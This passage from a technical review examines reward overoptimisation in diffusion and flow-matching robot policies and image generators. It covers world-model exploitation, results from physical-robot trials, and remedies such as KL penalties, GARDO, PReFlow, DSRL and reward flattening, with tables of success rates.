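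The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't strictly cover a diffusion policy that turns camera images into continuous commands. It also guarantees only that a misranked pair exists. The difference in value may be negligible, and the pair may never arise during training.

A second result limits the size of the problem. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for the next state, measured as total variation distance over all states and actions. With a discount factor γ, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. The model and reality can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each way as long as the effective horizon is at most

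H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

For an effective horizon of 50 steps, the highest possible return is 50. If a designer will accept misrankings of up to a tenth of that, ε is 5, and the formula requires δ to be below about 0.0023. At a horizon of 10 steps, the same relative tolerance allows a δ of about 0.012, five times as much. Nobody can check whether a video model's δ is that small, because δ is the error in the worst state, which the training data probably never covered, so the practical advice is to keep imagined attempts short.

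### What experiments with vision-language-action models measured

Chang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that success inside a world model can overstate success outside it. They trained a policy on LIBERO entirely in imagination. On the Object suite, success inside the world model climbed to about 85%, while true success stalled at 68.8%. But true success had started at 36.4%, and after 300 training steps it was 77.6%. The policy improved a lot, but less than the world model indicated. Part of the gap may also be the general over-optimism that *GroundedDream* found, which can arise without the policy exploiting the world model. The gap would have to widen during training to show that the policy was finding the world model's errors.

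Chang and colleagues also replayed recorded actions through the world model and compared the resulting advantages with the real ones. On the Spatial suite, the world model's advantages were less accurate than assuming every advantage was zero. Inaccurate advantages can still improve a policy if they push it in the right direction on average, and training only on imagined attempts raised success on this suite from 63.6% to 75.2%.

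These LIBERO results come from OpenVLA-OFT, which Chang and colleagues do not describe as a diffusion or flow policy. Their cloth-folding policy uses flow matching. Training it only in a world model changed its success rate on a real robot from 58% to 68%, with 50 attempts each. The increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a decline.

Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *NORA-1.5*, report a flow-matching policy that got worse on one task. Their world model predicts what the scene will look like after an action chunk, and the reward is high when the prediction resembles an image of the goal. They sampled several chunks for each situation, paired higher-scoring chunks with lower-scoring ones, and trained the policy to prefer the higher-scoring chunk in each pair. The table gives success rates in per cent on simulated tasks.

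| Reward | Pick up can | Move near | Drawer | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.8 | 78.7 | 62.2 | 77.9 |
| Resemblance to final goal | 93.6 | 73.9 | 61.6 | 76.4 |
| Resemblance to next subgoal | 95.5 | 81.8 | 58.8 | 78.7 |
| Closeness to demonstrated action | 92.8 | 86.0 | 64.4 | 81.2 |
| Final goal and demonstrated action | 94.0 | 88.0 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

With the final-goal reward, success at moving one object near another fell by almost 5 points. Hung and colleagues suggest that the reward ignores obstacles the robot must avoid in this task. They also suspect that the world model's predictions give a noisier signal for a distant goal than for the next subgoal, and the better result with subgoals supports that. The results don't establish that the policy exploited either flaw, because they don't show whether its score from the world model rose as its success fell. When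 the test scenes varied in appearance, the final-goal reward raised average success from 70.7% to 72.5%.

Most of the later improvement came from the reward for staying close to the demonstrations, which uses no world model. That reward alone raised the "move near" score to 86.0%, and adding the final-goal reward raised it to 88.0%.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, combined the two ideas in a single reward for a flow-matching policy. Their world model predicts frames for one action chunk at a time, and the reward is higher when these frames resemble those from an expert's actions. They compared three versions of the reward on LIBERO, where the original policy succeeded 86.6% of the time. Rewarding closeness to the expert's actions directly added 1.1 points, and comparing predicted frames with real ones added more. The best version also ran the expert's actions through the world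 model and compared the two predicted videos, which raised success to 91.1%. Any blur or distortion that the world model adds to both videos largely cancels out in this comparison.

This reward is hard to exploit because it is highest when the policy reproduces what the expert did, and because each imagined attempt is short, in line with the safe-horizon result. A chunk could still score well if it looked right but missed the object by a centimetre, but success also rose by 3 to 7 points when Li and colleagues shifted the objects or the robot's starting position. The policy's actions covered a wider range after training, perhaps because the training objective rewards randomness. The drawback, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the policy can't learn to do much better than the expert.

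*WMPO* (2025) compares a robot's behaviour before and after training in a world model. When fitting a square onto a peg, the original policy kept pushing after the square had caught on the peg. The trained policy lifted the square, realigned it and tried again. Its attempts were also faster and smoother. In the comparison that Chang and colleagues cite, WMPO raised average success on LIBERO from 40.5% to 50.9%, again starting from OpenVLA-OFT, but brought no gain on the longest tasks. This could be because world-model errors have the most time to build up on those tasks, but it could also be because the starting policy succeeded on only 13.8% of attempts at them.

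Other papers describe exploitation as a risk without measuring it. *WoVR* (2026) defines hallucination as a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes and designs its training around this problem, but a mismatch in the world model doesn't show that a policy has learned to seek it out. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports a decline when reproducing VLAW's training procedure, and attributes part of it to imagined videos that don't match the commanded actions. A policy trained on such videos learns to associate the wrong action with a good outcome, which can lower success even without exploitation, as mislabelled demonstrations would.

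## Trials on physical robots

On physical robots, people usually supply the reward by judging whether each attempt succeeded, which avoids many errors of learned reward models and world models. Researchers report large gains in the main trials. The clearest losses came when researchers deliberately withheld information from a critic. Few trials could have detected losses from optimising a policy too strongly against a good critic, because most tested only one setting per method.

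### A guidance weight chosen in simulation

Kim and colleagues compared AGF with QGF, the method of Zhou and colleagues, on a six-jointed arm. The policy was MolmoAct2, fine-tuned on 424 demonstrations. In the short task, the robot had 30 seconds to put a ball on a plate and release it. In the long task, it had 45 seconds to open a box, put the ball inside and close the box fully. They tested every method from the same starting layouts, which they restored by comparing camera images. The table gives success rates in per cent.

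| Task | Attempts per method | Unguided | QGF | AGF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball on plate | 50 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 88.0 |
| Ball in closed box | 25 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 76.0 |
| Both | 75 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 84.0 |

AGF succeeded from 17 layouts where the unguided policy failed, and failed from 4 where the unguided policy succeeded. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), though the gain on the short task alone could be. For QGF, the corresponding counts were 9 and 8, similar to what a second run of the unguided policy might produce.

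Kim and colleagues used the guidance weights with the highest average gain in their simulated sweep, 1 for QGF and 4 for AGF, without tuning them on the robot. That sweep used SmolVLA on LIBERO, so the policy, critic and tasks all differed from those in the robot trial. When they tuned QGF for MolmoAct2 in simulation, the best weight was 0.25 on two suites, 0.5 on another and 2 on the last. A weight of 1 could therefore have been too strong or too weak for this robot.

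The result shows that a weight that works in simulation may bring no benefit on a robot, which is a reason to prefer methods that work over a wide range of weights. It isn't evidence of overoptimisation, because QGF did no worse than the unguided policy. Because each method was tested at only one weight, we also can't tell whether weaker guidance would have helped QGF or stronger guidance would have hurt AGF.

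The researchers also scored each step of the long task separately. QGF opened the box more often than the unguided policy (18 times against 15) but closed it less often (14 against 17). Both differences could be due to chance. The step scores also showed that the robot sometimes closed the box without putting the ball in. A reward for a closed lid would have counted those attempts as successes.

### A large gain from a small correction

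In *Guided Action Flow*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain from essentially the same update as QGF. They kept SmolVLA frozen, recorded 40 attempts on each of six tabletop tasks, and used the successes and failures to train a critic for each task. Over 40 test attempts per task, guidance raised the average success rate from 60.0% to 82.5%. With altered lighting or an extra object on the table, the rate rose from 34.2% to 49.2%.

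Critics with missing inputs produced the most relevant result for overoptimisation. On two tasks, guidance from the full critic raised success by 20.0 percentage points over the unguided policy. A critic trained without camera images lowered it by 21.3 points, and one trained without the robot's joint and gripper positions lowered it by 17.5. The policy still received all its usual inputs. Without camera images, a critic can't locate the bottle, so it can only favour movements that tend to work on average. This is the closest any of these trials comes to showing a critic misleading a diffusion policy on hardware, although confirming this would require the critic's scores.

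In another control, they replaced the critic's gradient with a random push of the same size, and success fell 13.3 points below the unguided policy. This drop is hard to explain. The critic's guidance changed an action chunk by only about 3% to 5% of the typical distance between two chunks that the unguided policy samples for the same observation. Random pushes should change the chunk even less, because their direction changes at every denoising step and they partly cancel out. The policy already works with much larger variation between its own samples, so changes this small should have little effect on its success rate.

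Some of the difference may therefore come from small changes between robot sessions, such as in lighting or object placement. The same doubt applies to the gains, although chance is unlikely to explain an improvement on all six tasks. Alternating trials of the methods, starting from matched object layouts, would reduce this problem.

Every robot run used the same guidance strength. Yang and colleagues tried other strengths only on recorded observations, where they measured how much the actions changed, not whether the robot succeeded.

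### RL-100 and its checks on the critic

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, changed the policy's weights instead of guiding it. They trained diffusion policies for eight tasks, including pouring nuts, unscrewing a nut from a bolt and folding a cardboard box with two arms. Training has three stages:

1. The policy imitates between 29 and 400 human demonstrations, depending on the task.
2. Offline reinforcement learning improves the policy in rounds. After each round, the robot makes new attempts, which join the dataset, and the policy trains by imitation on the enlarged dataset before the next round.
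3. A shorter period of online reinforcement learning on the robot targets the remaining failures.

For every task except Push-T, a person pressed a key when the robot succeeded, which gave the robot a reward of 1. Small penalties discouraged slow and jerky movement. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. Its reward came from a formula that favoured bringing the block closer to the target pose and penalised jerky actions and leaving the block still.

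The offline stage depends most on the critic, so it has the most safeguards. The critic learns by implicit Q-learning, and the updates change only the probabilities of recorded actions. As in DPPO, the algorithm limits how much one update can change the probability of each denoising step. The researchers also cap the noise at each step. In simulation, training oscillated without a cap, and a very tight cap hindered learning.

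Each update must also pass a further check. A learned world model predicts what the new policy would do, and the critic adds up the values of the predicted states and actions. The update is accepted only if this total exceeds the current policy's by at least 5%.

This check is weaker than it looks because it relies on the same critic as the update. If the critic overrates squeezing an orange hard, a policy that squeezes harder will get a higher total and pass. The check is better at catching updates that lead to situations the critic rates as bad. Lei and colleagues ablated the noise cap but not this check, so the check's contribution is unknown.

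New attempts on the robot are probably the stronger safeguard. The offline stage collected about 4,600 of them across the eight tasks, and a person judged every outcome for seven of the tasks. The online stage then replaced the critic's scores for individual actions with the rewards the robot received and an estimate of each state's value.

The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the eight tasks, and the average across all eight. Most of the rates are based on 50 attempts per task at each stage.

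| Task | Imitation | After offline stage | After online stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | 64 | 90 | 100 |
| Pouring | 48 | 92 | 100 |
| Removing a squeezed orange | 76 | 86 | 100 |
| Box folding | 48 | 96 | 100 |
| Average of eight tasks | 67.8 | 91.8 | 100 |

The final policies, including a faster version that generates actions in one step, succeeded in all 1,000 test attempts. For a single task, 50 successes in 50 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 94%.

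Push-T is the most informative task here because its training reward differed from its test of success. The robot could have exploited the reward by nudging the block back and forth to avoid the penalty for stillness. Success required fitting the block into a slot with 3 mm to spare on each side, and the success rate rose at every stage. The reward was therefore a good enough proxy for success over the amount of training the policy received.

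In the other tasks, human judgement both provided the reward and defined success in the tests, so performance under new conditions is a more independent measure. Without retraining, the policies averaged 90% success across six changes, such as pouring water instead of nuts, and 96% when people pulled or pushed objects during the task. Lei and colleagues give these figures only for the policies trained with reinforcement learning. Testing the imitation policies under the same conditions would show whether that training improved or reduced robustness.

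### RECAP and strong guidance

Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, also relied on human judgement to train *π*0.6*. In each round of their method, RECAP, robots attempt a task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. The researchers then train a value function to predict the time to success from each situation. They train the policy on all the data, with an extra text input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot acts, this input is set to positive.

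The advantage of a recorded action is

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(situation after 50 steps) − V(situation now)

The value function therefore scores only situations that a robot has reached, and doesn't need to estimate the value of untried actions. It can still score a situation wrongly, but the policy can't search for new actions that exploit the error. Human corrections always count as positive. Each round starts again from the pretrained model, which Amin and colleagues found helped avoid drift over successive rounds.

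Amin and colleagues use a guidance weight of 1 by default, and 1.5 to 2.5 where that helps. They warn that high weights make the robot aggressive, which is the most direct statement about excessive guidance in these hardware trials, but they don't report success rates at the higher weights. As with CFGRL, the aggressive behaviour could come from the sampler's extrapolation rather than the critic.

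The main setting they adjust is the threshold for a positive label. During fine-tuning, about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts usually qualifies. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they raised the threshold so that only about 10% qualified, because the initial policy was reliable but slow.

A stricter threshold also increases optimisation pressure. If a share p of the actions qualifies in every situation, imitating only those actions moves the policy log(1/p) nats from the data. That is 0.9 nats when 40% of actions qualify and 2.3 nats when 10% do, about the same as best-of-6 and best-of-27. Unlike best-of-N, RECAP scores each action by what happened after a robot or an operator carried it out.

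The tasks were long, with time limits from 200 seconds for making a double espresso to 600 seconds for assembling, labelling and stacking a box. Human raters judged each attempt on several aspects of quality. Adding data from the robot more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and for a varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. Box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 in which an operator intervened. The success rate rose after the first round, but the robot completed fewer boxes per hour. After the second round, it completed about twice as many per hour as at the start.

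In another experiment, the initial policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. Amin and colleagues made a centred, upward-facing collar part of the definition of success, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the policy succeeded 97% of the time. If the raters had ignored the collar, their labels would have given the policy no signal to correct it.

### Replacing the human judge

Human labels take time, so some robot trials use a learned reward instead. In the physical-arm runs by Lee and colleagues, the less accurate reward model produced the weaker policy. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a similar result for a robot that learns to put a lid on a pot. An off-the-shelf vision-language model often judged failed attempts as successes, and the policy trained with it was much weaker than one trained with a manually defined success test. A policy trained with a reward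 model improved by using demonstrations matched the one trained with the manual test. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than that of the policy trained with the off-the-shelf model.

As with Gemini's scoring errors, the weaker result doesn't show that the policy learned to exploit the false successes. The experiment also used a general reinforcement-learning method, so it is better evidence about rewards than about diffusion policies.

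A learned reward can also work well. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model compares camera images to estimate the robot's progress, and this estimate serves as the reward. Training on it raised success on four tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, and human help during training raised success to as much as 100%. The policy generates actions as tokens rather than by denoising, as a diffusion policy would.

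### Finding the peak on a robot

None of these trials measured a robot's success at increasing optimisation strengths, so success could fall at high strengths on physical robots without anyone having recorded it. Optimising past a good setting is also riskier on a physical robot than in simulation, because a robot that moves too aggressively can damage itself or its surroundings. For example, Lei and colleagues did not test their one-step policy on removing squeezed oranges, for safety reasons, because the policy was sensitive to noise and the movement already contained sudden jumps.

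Small samples are another obstacle. Researchers need about 250 attempts at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 85% to 75%, so a sweep of five guidance weights would take about 1,250. Attempts in RL-100's two reinforcement-learning stages averaged about 45 seconds, and at that pace the sweep would take 16 hours. That is a lot for one graph but much less than the roughly 97 hours those two stages took. Testing every setting from the same starting layouts would reduce the number of attempts needed.

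Researchers should also record more than the success rate. In RL-100's pouring task, nuts that bounce out of the plate don't count against the robot, so a policy could pour faster and scatter more of them without lowering its success rate. As the guidance weight rises, contact force, spills and near-collisions might worsen before the success rate falls. Researchers could measure all of these in the same sweep, along with the critic's score, and stop before the robot reached a dangerous setting.

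## Remedies that limit how far the policy moves

A proxy reward is usually most accurate near its training data, so the most common protection against overoptimisation is to keep the tuned model close to its starting point. If the starting point is poor, this can limit how much the model improves.

### The KL penalty in image tuning

Image researchers usually subtract a penalty from the training reward:

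maximise E[proxy reward] − β · KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

Most control methods aim for the same compromise between raising the proxy reward and staying close to the original policy, and the solution is again the exponential tilt. The penalty therefore weakens the effect of every difference in proxy score, whether accurate or mistaken. This slows useful learning as well as reward hacking, and it leaves the proxy's mistakes uncorrected.

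The table shows He and colleagues' results from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. The two GRPO runs omit the usual division by the spread of scores in a group, and this omission slightly reduced the damage.

| Training | GenEval (trained on) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
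| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

With the penalty, neither held-out score fell, but GenEval gained little more than half as much. A slower run would look safer at step 2,000 anyway, because it has optimised less. A second experiment, with a training method called DiffusionNFT, helps separate the penalty's own effect from the effect of optimising less. Without a penalty, GenEval reached 0.94 and HPSv3 fell to 5.66. With a penalty and three times as many steps, GenEval reached 0.90 and HPSv3 was 10.04. The penalty therefore did more than delay the damage, unlike in the language-model runs of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, but it didn't stop it. Between steps 400 and 1,200 of the penalised run, HPSv3 dropped from 11.51 to 10.04, and the aesthetic score, which was 5.07 for the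 untuned model, dropped from 4.87 to 4.55.

The penalty limits learning most for abilities that the reference model lacks. In the test of drawing exactly ten objects, training without a penalty raised accuracy from 1% to 28%, while training with β = 0.04 raised it to only 9%.

### GARDO's selective penalty

GARDO tries to avoid this drawback by penalising only images whose reward looks suspicious. It computes the share of the batch that each image outscores on the training reward, then subtracts the average share that the image outscores on two other reward models, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. A large difference means that only the training reward rates the image highly. At the start of training, the penalty applies to the 10% of images with the largest differences. The algorithm raises or lowers that percentage as the differences grow or shrink.

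GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 gradient steps at the latest. Finally, it multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which rewards good images that differ from the others.

The full GARDO method matched the GenEval score of unpenalised training and avoided most of the fall in HPSv3. It also drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, more often than any GRPO run. But HPSv3 and PickScore ended slightly below the untuned model, so GARDO reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. These two scores are the fairest evidence. He and colleagues also count the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward as unseen measures, but GARDO uses them to choose which images to penalise. In the DiffusionNFT experiment, GARDO raised HPSv3 to 12.17,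 but diversity fell from 21.8 to 14.6.

Resetting the reference also removes any fixed limit on the total distance. Each reset lets the model move away again from its current position, and a run of 2,000 gradient steps has at least 20 resets. The selective penalty may still discourage the worst images, but He and colleagues don't test it without the resets, so its own contribution is unknown.

The GARDO paper tests its method only on images. A robot version would need independent scorers for each action chunk, but critics trained on the same attempts may share the same errors.

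### A penalty along the denoising path

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bring the KL penalty to diffusion policies. Their method, BDPO, adds up the divergence at every denoising step, as FDPP does. At step n, the new policy and the reference policy each predict a mean for the slightly cleaner action, and both add noise with variance σₙ². The penalty for one action is

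Σₙ ‖μₙ(new) − μₙ(reference)‖² / (2σₙ²)

This sum generally exceeds the divergence between finished actions, because two policies can take different paths to the same action. Gao and colleagues prove that both penalties nevertheless lead to the same best policy. That policy differs from the reference only in how often it produces each finished action, so the path adds no extra divergence.

BDPO also subtracts the penalty when it trains the critic, so an action's value accounts for penalties on later departures. A second set of networks estimates the value of partially denoised actions, so each denoising step can be trained separately, without backpropagation through the whole chain.

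On nine simulated movement datasets, BDPO averaged 94.7, where 100 is expert performance, compared with 92.9 for DAC. On six maze datasets, it averaged 83.7, compared with 79.1 for the best earlier method. These scores are weak evidence about the penalty itself, because BDPO also trains ten pessimistic critics and executes the best of ten sampled actions.

When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, weakening it generally improved performance, but on the medium walker data performance fell once the penalty became too weak. DAC's critic values had grown out of control on the same dataset, so the critic may be easy to exploit there, although Gao and colleagues plot performance but not the critic's values. When they replaced the diffusion policy with a simpler one, too weak a penalty made performance swing widely and sometimes collapse.

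The right penalty strength depends on the task. The chosen β (η in the paper) ranges from 0.5 to 10, and it was kept fixed because adjusting it automatically made the penalty fluctuate. The weakest penalty was for the Half-Cheetah robot, which had done well in the DAC experiments even when its policy moved far from the data.

A poor reference policy does the most harm when it rarely takes good actions. If the reference takes a good action once in 1,000 tries, then under the exponential tilt that action must be worth 6.9β more than the alternatives before the new policy takes it half the time. Poor average performance matters less. The policy that generated the medium datasets performs at about 30% of expert level, yet BDPO scored 96 with the walker and 99 with the hopper, presumably because the data contain enough good actions.

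### Small changes to sampled actions

KL divergence measures how rare an action is under the reference policy and takes no account of how far it lies from a common one. If every demonstration grasps a cup within a millimetre of the same spot, a grasp 5 mm higher can be as improbable as a wild swing. Ha and colleagues therefore penalise distance from a sampled action instead. Their method, PReFlow, takes an action a from the reference policy and adds a change Δ, which a second flow network draws from an approximation to

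exp(τ · Q(s, a + Δ) − ‖Δ‖²/(2δ²))

A larger δ permits larger changes, and a larger τ gives more weight to the critic.

This limit is soft. If the critic's slope near a is constant, the action moves by τδ² times that slope on average. With τ = 30 and δ = 0.1, both typical settings in the experiments, a slope of 1 moves the action by 0.3, and a slope of 5 moves it by 1.5. A steep false peak in the critic therefore moves the action furthest, which is the opposite of what a safeguard should do. When the critic rates all nearby actions equally, the second network still adds random noise of size δ, which can slightly worsen an action that needs precision.

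For some groups of tasks, PReFlow adjusts τ during training to keep the average size of the change near a target, but this target can be loose. On a puzzle with a four-by-four grid of buttons, Ha and colleagues chose a δ of 0.9 and a target that together allow a typical change of about 1.3 in each coordinate, which ranges only from −1 to 1. PReFlow had its largest lead over other methods on this puzzle, where the limit barely restricted the change. The puzzle's dataset of 100 million steps may have made the critic reliable far from the sampled actions.

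Refinement works well even with a poor reference policy. On four groups of OGBench tasks, the reference policy succeeded 2% to 4% of the time, and refining a single sampled action raised this to between 54% and 79%. Ha and colleagues also varied δ and τ and found that success depended on both. They did not record the critic's values, so their results do not show whether a small δ prevents overoptimisation.

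### Steering through the input noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the robot's observations completely determine the action. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses this to improve a policy without changing its weights. Its method, DSRL, trains a small second policy that observes the state and chooses the noise vector, which would otherwise be random. The frozen diffusion policy then turns the vector into an action. Almost any reinforcement-learning method will work, because the learning algorithm can treat the diffusion policy as part of the environment. DSRL needs no backpropagation through the sampling steps, and it could even improve a policy available only through an online service.

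Several noise vectors often lead to nearly the same action, so DSRL learns about many vectors from one recorded action, which helps it learn quickly. In some cases on physical robots, it raised success from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 attempts. It also improved π0.

A frozen policy can still produce actions unlike those in its training data when DSRL chooses its noise. Random sampling could in principle produce any noise vector that DSRL chooses, but some are so improbable that they would never occur in practice. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that the policy matches the demonstrations only when its noise is Gaussian.

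The reaching arm from the theory section is an extreme case in which freezing the weights gives no protection. Its reference policy is N(0,1), and an exact flow sampler maps each noise value to an action of the same value, so choosing the noise is the same as choosing the action. If the proxy rewards speed without limit, DSRL will pick larger and larger noise values, and past about 4.2 the arm does worse than under the reference policy.

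A cap on the noise would help, and in this example a cap of 2 would limit the arm to its best speed. But for a chunk of 350 numbers, the same cap on each number is a much looser limit. A random noise vector of that size has a length of about 19, while a vector with every entry at 2 has a length of 37, far longer than any the network was trained on.

DSRL makes strange actions less likely in many settings but does not rule them out. How much protection it gives also depends on how varied the demonstrations are. When they are nearly identical, even unusual noise moves the action only slightly, but DSRL then has little to improve. Widely varied demonstrations give it more room both to improve the policy and to exploit the critic. A policy can also fail through ordinary actions alone, as MolmoAct2 did when best-of-N chose among its own samples.

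Ha and colleagues compare success rates for several of these methods on OGBench. Each cell of the table shows the percentage after offline training, followed by the percentage after a further 500,000 steps of online practice.

| Method | How it changes the reference policy | Four-by-four puzzle | Three cubes | All 50 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSRL | Chooses the noise | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 60 |
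| IFQL | Selects among samples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 34 → 49 |
| QAM | Retrains with a KL penalty | 0 → 3 | 3 → 70 | 44 → 70 |
| TRQAM | Retrains to a set KL budget | 0 → 0 | 5 → 76 | 38 → 72 |
| FEdit | Adds a Gaussian change to the action | 34 → 100 | 2 → 40 | 33 → 79 |
| PReFlow | Adds a change from a second flow | 66 → 100 | 7 → 75 | 53 → 91 |

On the puzzle, the four methods that rely on the reference policy's own actions stayed at or near zero even after online practice, while both methods that alter the action reached 100%. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that staying close to a poor reference limits performance. The puzzle's reward is also sparse, so a policy that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. TRQAM's KL budget did not clearly improve on QAM's fixed penalty, because its average was lower offline and only slightly higher after practice. PReFlow's lead is partly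 due to tuning, because Ha and colleagues chose its settings by its success on the same tasks.

These scores don't show whether DSRL resists overoptimisation. Researchers could test this by raising a cap on the noise in stages and recording both the critic's value and the success rate at each stage. Noise steering doesn't make up for a bad reward. When Lee and colleagues used it to train their simulated policies, true success still depended strongly on the accuracy of the reward model.

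### Choosing the guidance weight after training

In ordinary training, optimisation pressure grows with the number of updates, and early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that does best on a separate test. An engineer can choose a guidance weight in the same way, by trying several on a frozen policy and keeping the one with the highest success rate. This requires no retraining, and the weight can be changed later. It guards directly against overoptimisation because the choice depends on the success rate, not on the critic's values. However, a weight chosen on one task may be wrong for another.

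Kim and colleagues tested this by choosing each task's weight using the other tasks in its suite. The table extends the earlier LIBERO comparison to all three of their benchmarks. It shows the average gain over the unguided policy for three ways of choosing the weight, in percentage points calculated from their success rates.

| Benchmark and method | Each task's own results | Whole suite's results | Other tasks' results |
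| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO, QGF | 5.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| LIBERO, AGF | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| RoboCasa, QGF | 5.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| RoboCasa, AGF | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| LIBERO-Pro, QGF | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| LIBERO-Pro, AGF | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The gains shrink from left to right, as expected. Each task had only 50 attempts per weight, so the best of several weights will look better than it is even if they all work equally well. In the last column, which avoids this bias, AGF keeps most of its gain on LIBERO, where its selected weight was usually the same whichever task was left out, and QGF loses nearly all of its gain. On LIBERO-Pro the order reverses, and neither remaining gain is large enough to rule out chance. For someone choosing a weight for a new task, the gain over no guidance matters more than the result Kim and colleagues emphasise, that AGF beat QGF in most of these comparisons.

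The test measures whether a weight transfers between tasks, not whether the critic misleads the policy at high weights. A weight can transfer badly just because tasks need different amounts of guidance. This seems to have happened on LIBERO-10, the suite where the reference policy was weakest, with a success rate of 33.6%. AGF gained 8.4 points there when each task had its own weight, but nothing when the weight came from the other tasks. A weak policy may therefore benefit most from guidance, but only when there are enough attempts to tune the weight for each task.

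## Remedies that make the reward signal harder to exploit

A KL penalty or a cap on the size of each update keeps a policy near its starting point but does not correct errors in the reward. Other remedies work on the reward itself. In image generation, researchers have smoothed the reward and added scores for flaws it does not measure. In control, they have mostly tried to stop critics from overestimating the value of actions.

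### Flattening an image reward

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different answer. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward hacking is similar. Where the reward rises steeply around a picture, a generator can find tiny changes that raise the score without improving the picture. Their method, RSA-FT, therefore replaces the score of an image x with the lowest score nearby:

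r_flat(x) = min r(x + δ), over all changes δ no larger than ρ

Finding the exact minimum would take too much computation, so the algorithm takes one step of size ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, then uses the reward's gradient at the altered image. It takes a similar step in the generator's weights. The reward model needs no retraining.

To a first approximation, the flattened reward is r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, the original score minus a penalty for steepness. The penalty removes narrow false peaks but has little effect on broad errors. In the reaching-arm example, the proxy has the same slope everywhere, so flattening subtracts the same amount from every action and the arm speeds up as before. A general bias in the reward towards saturated colours could persist for the same reason.

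Kim and Sim measured the reward's steepness while they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS. Held-out scores were lower when the reward was steeper, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Steepness and quality may both change as training goes on, so these correlations don't show that one causes the other.

They then added flattening to four training methods that use reward gradients. The untuned model scored 23.57 on HPS and 20.55 on PickScore.

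| Training method | HPS (trained on) | HPS with flattening | PickScore | PickScore with flattening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |

Flattening raised both HPS and PickScore every time, but this may be mainly because it made training more effective, so the gains are limited evidence that it reduces overoptimisation. Only ordinary AlignProp ended with a PickScore below the untuned model's. Across all eight runs, a higher HPS nearly always came with a higher PickScore, with or without flattening.

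Stable Diffusion 3 provides a better test, because ordinary training raised its HPS while PickScore fell from 22.40 to 22.37 with ReFL and 22.33 with DRTune. With flattening, HPS rose further and PickScore was 22.41 with both methods. These differences are tiny, and several reward models can be wrong together, as Shen and colleagues found. Kim and Sim also ran a comparison with 17 human raters, which they consider too small for firm conclusions.

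Altering only the image or only the weights doesn't always help. With DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5, either change alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, while combining them avoided the drop.

### Adding a detector for artefacts

Hong and colleagues found that existing reward models often fail to detect warped objects and extra limbs. Their remedy, ArtifactReward, asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as an extra reward. They refined the question using about 200 labelled images, without training the model. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the question in response to the model's mistakes and kept the versions that best separated clean images from flawed ones.

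ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs, compared with 133 for ImageReward, the best of the existing models. Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of their training rewards. The table shows GPT-4o's realism ratings for the generators with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
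| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untuned) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

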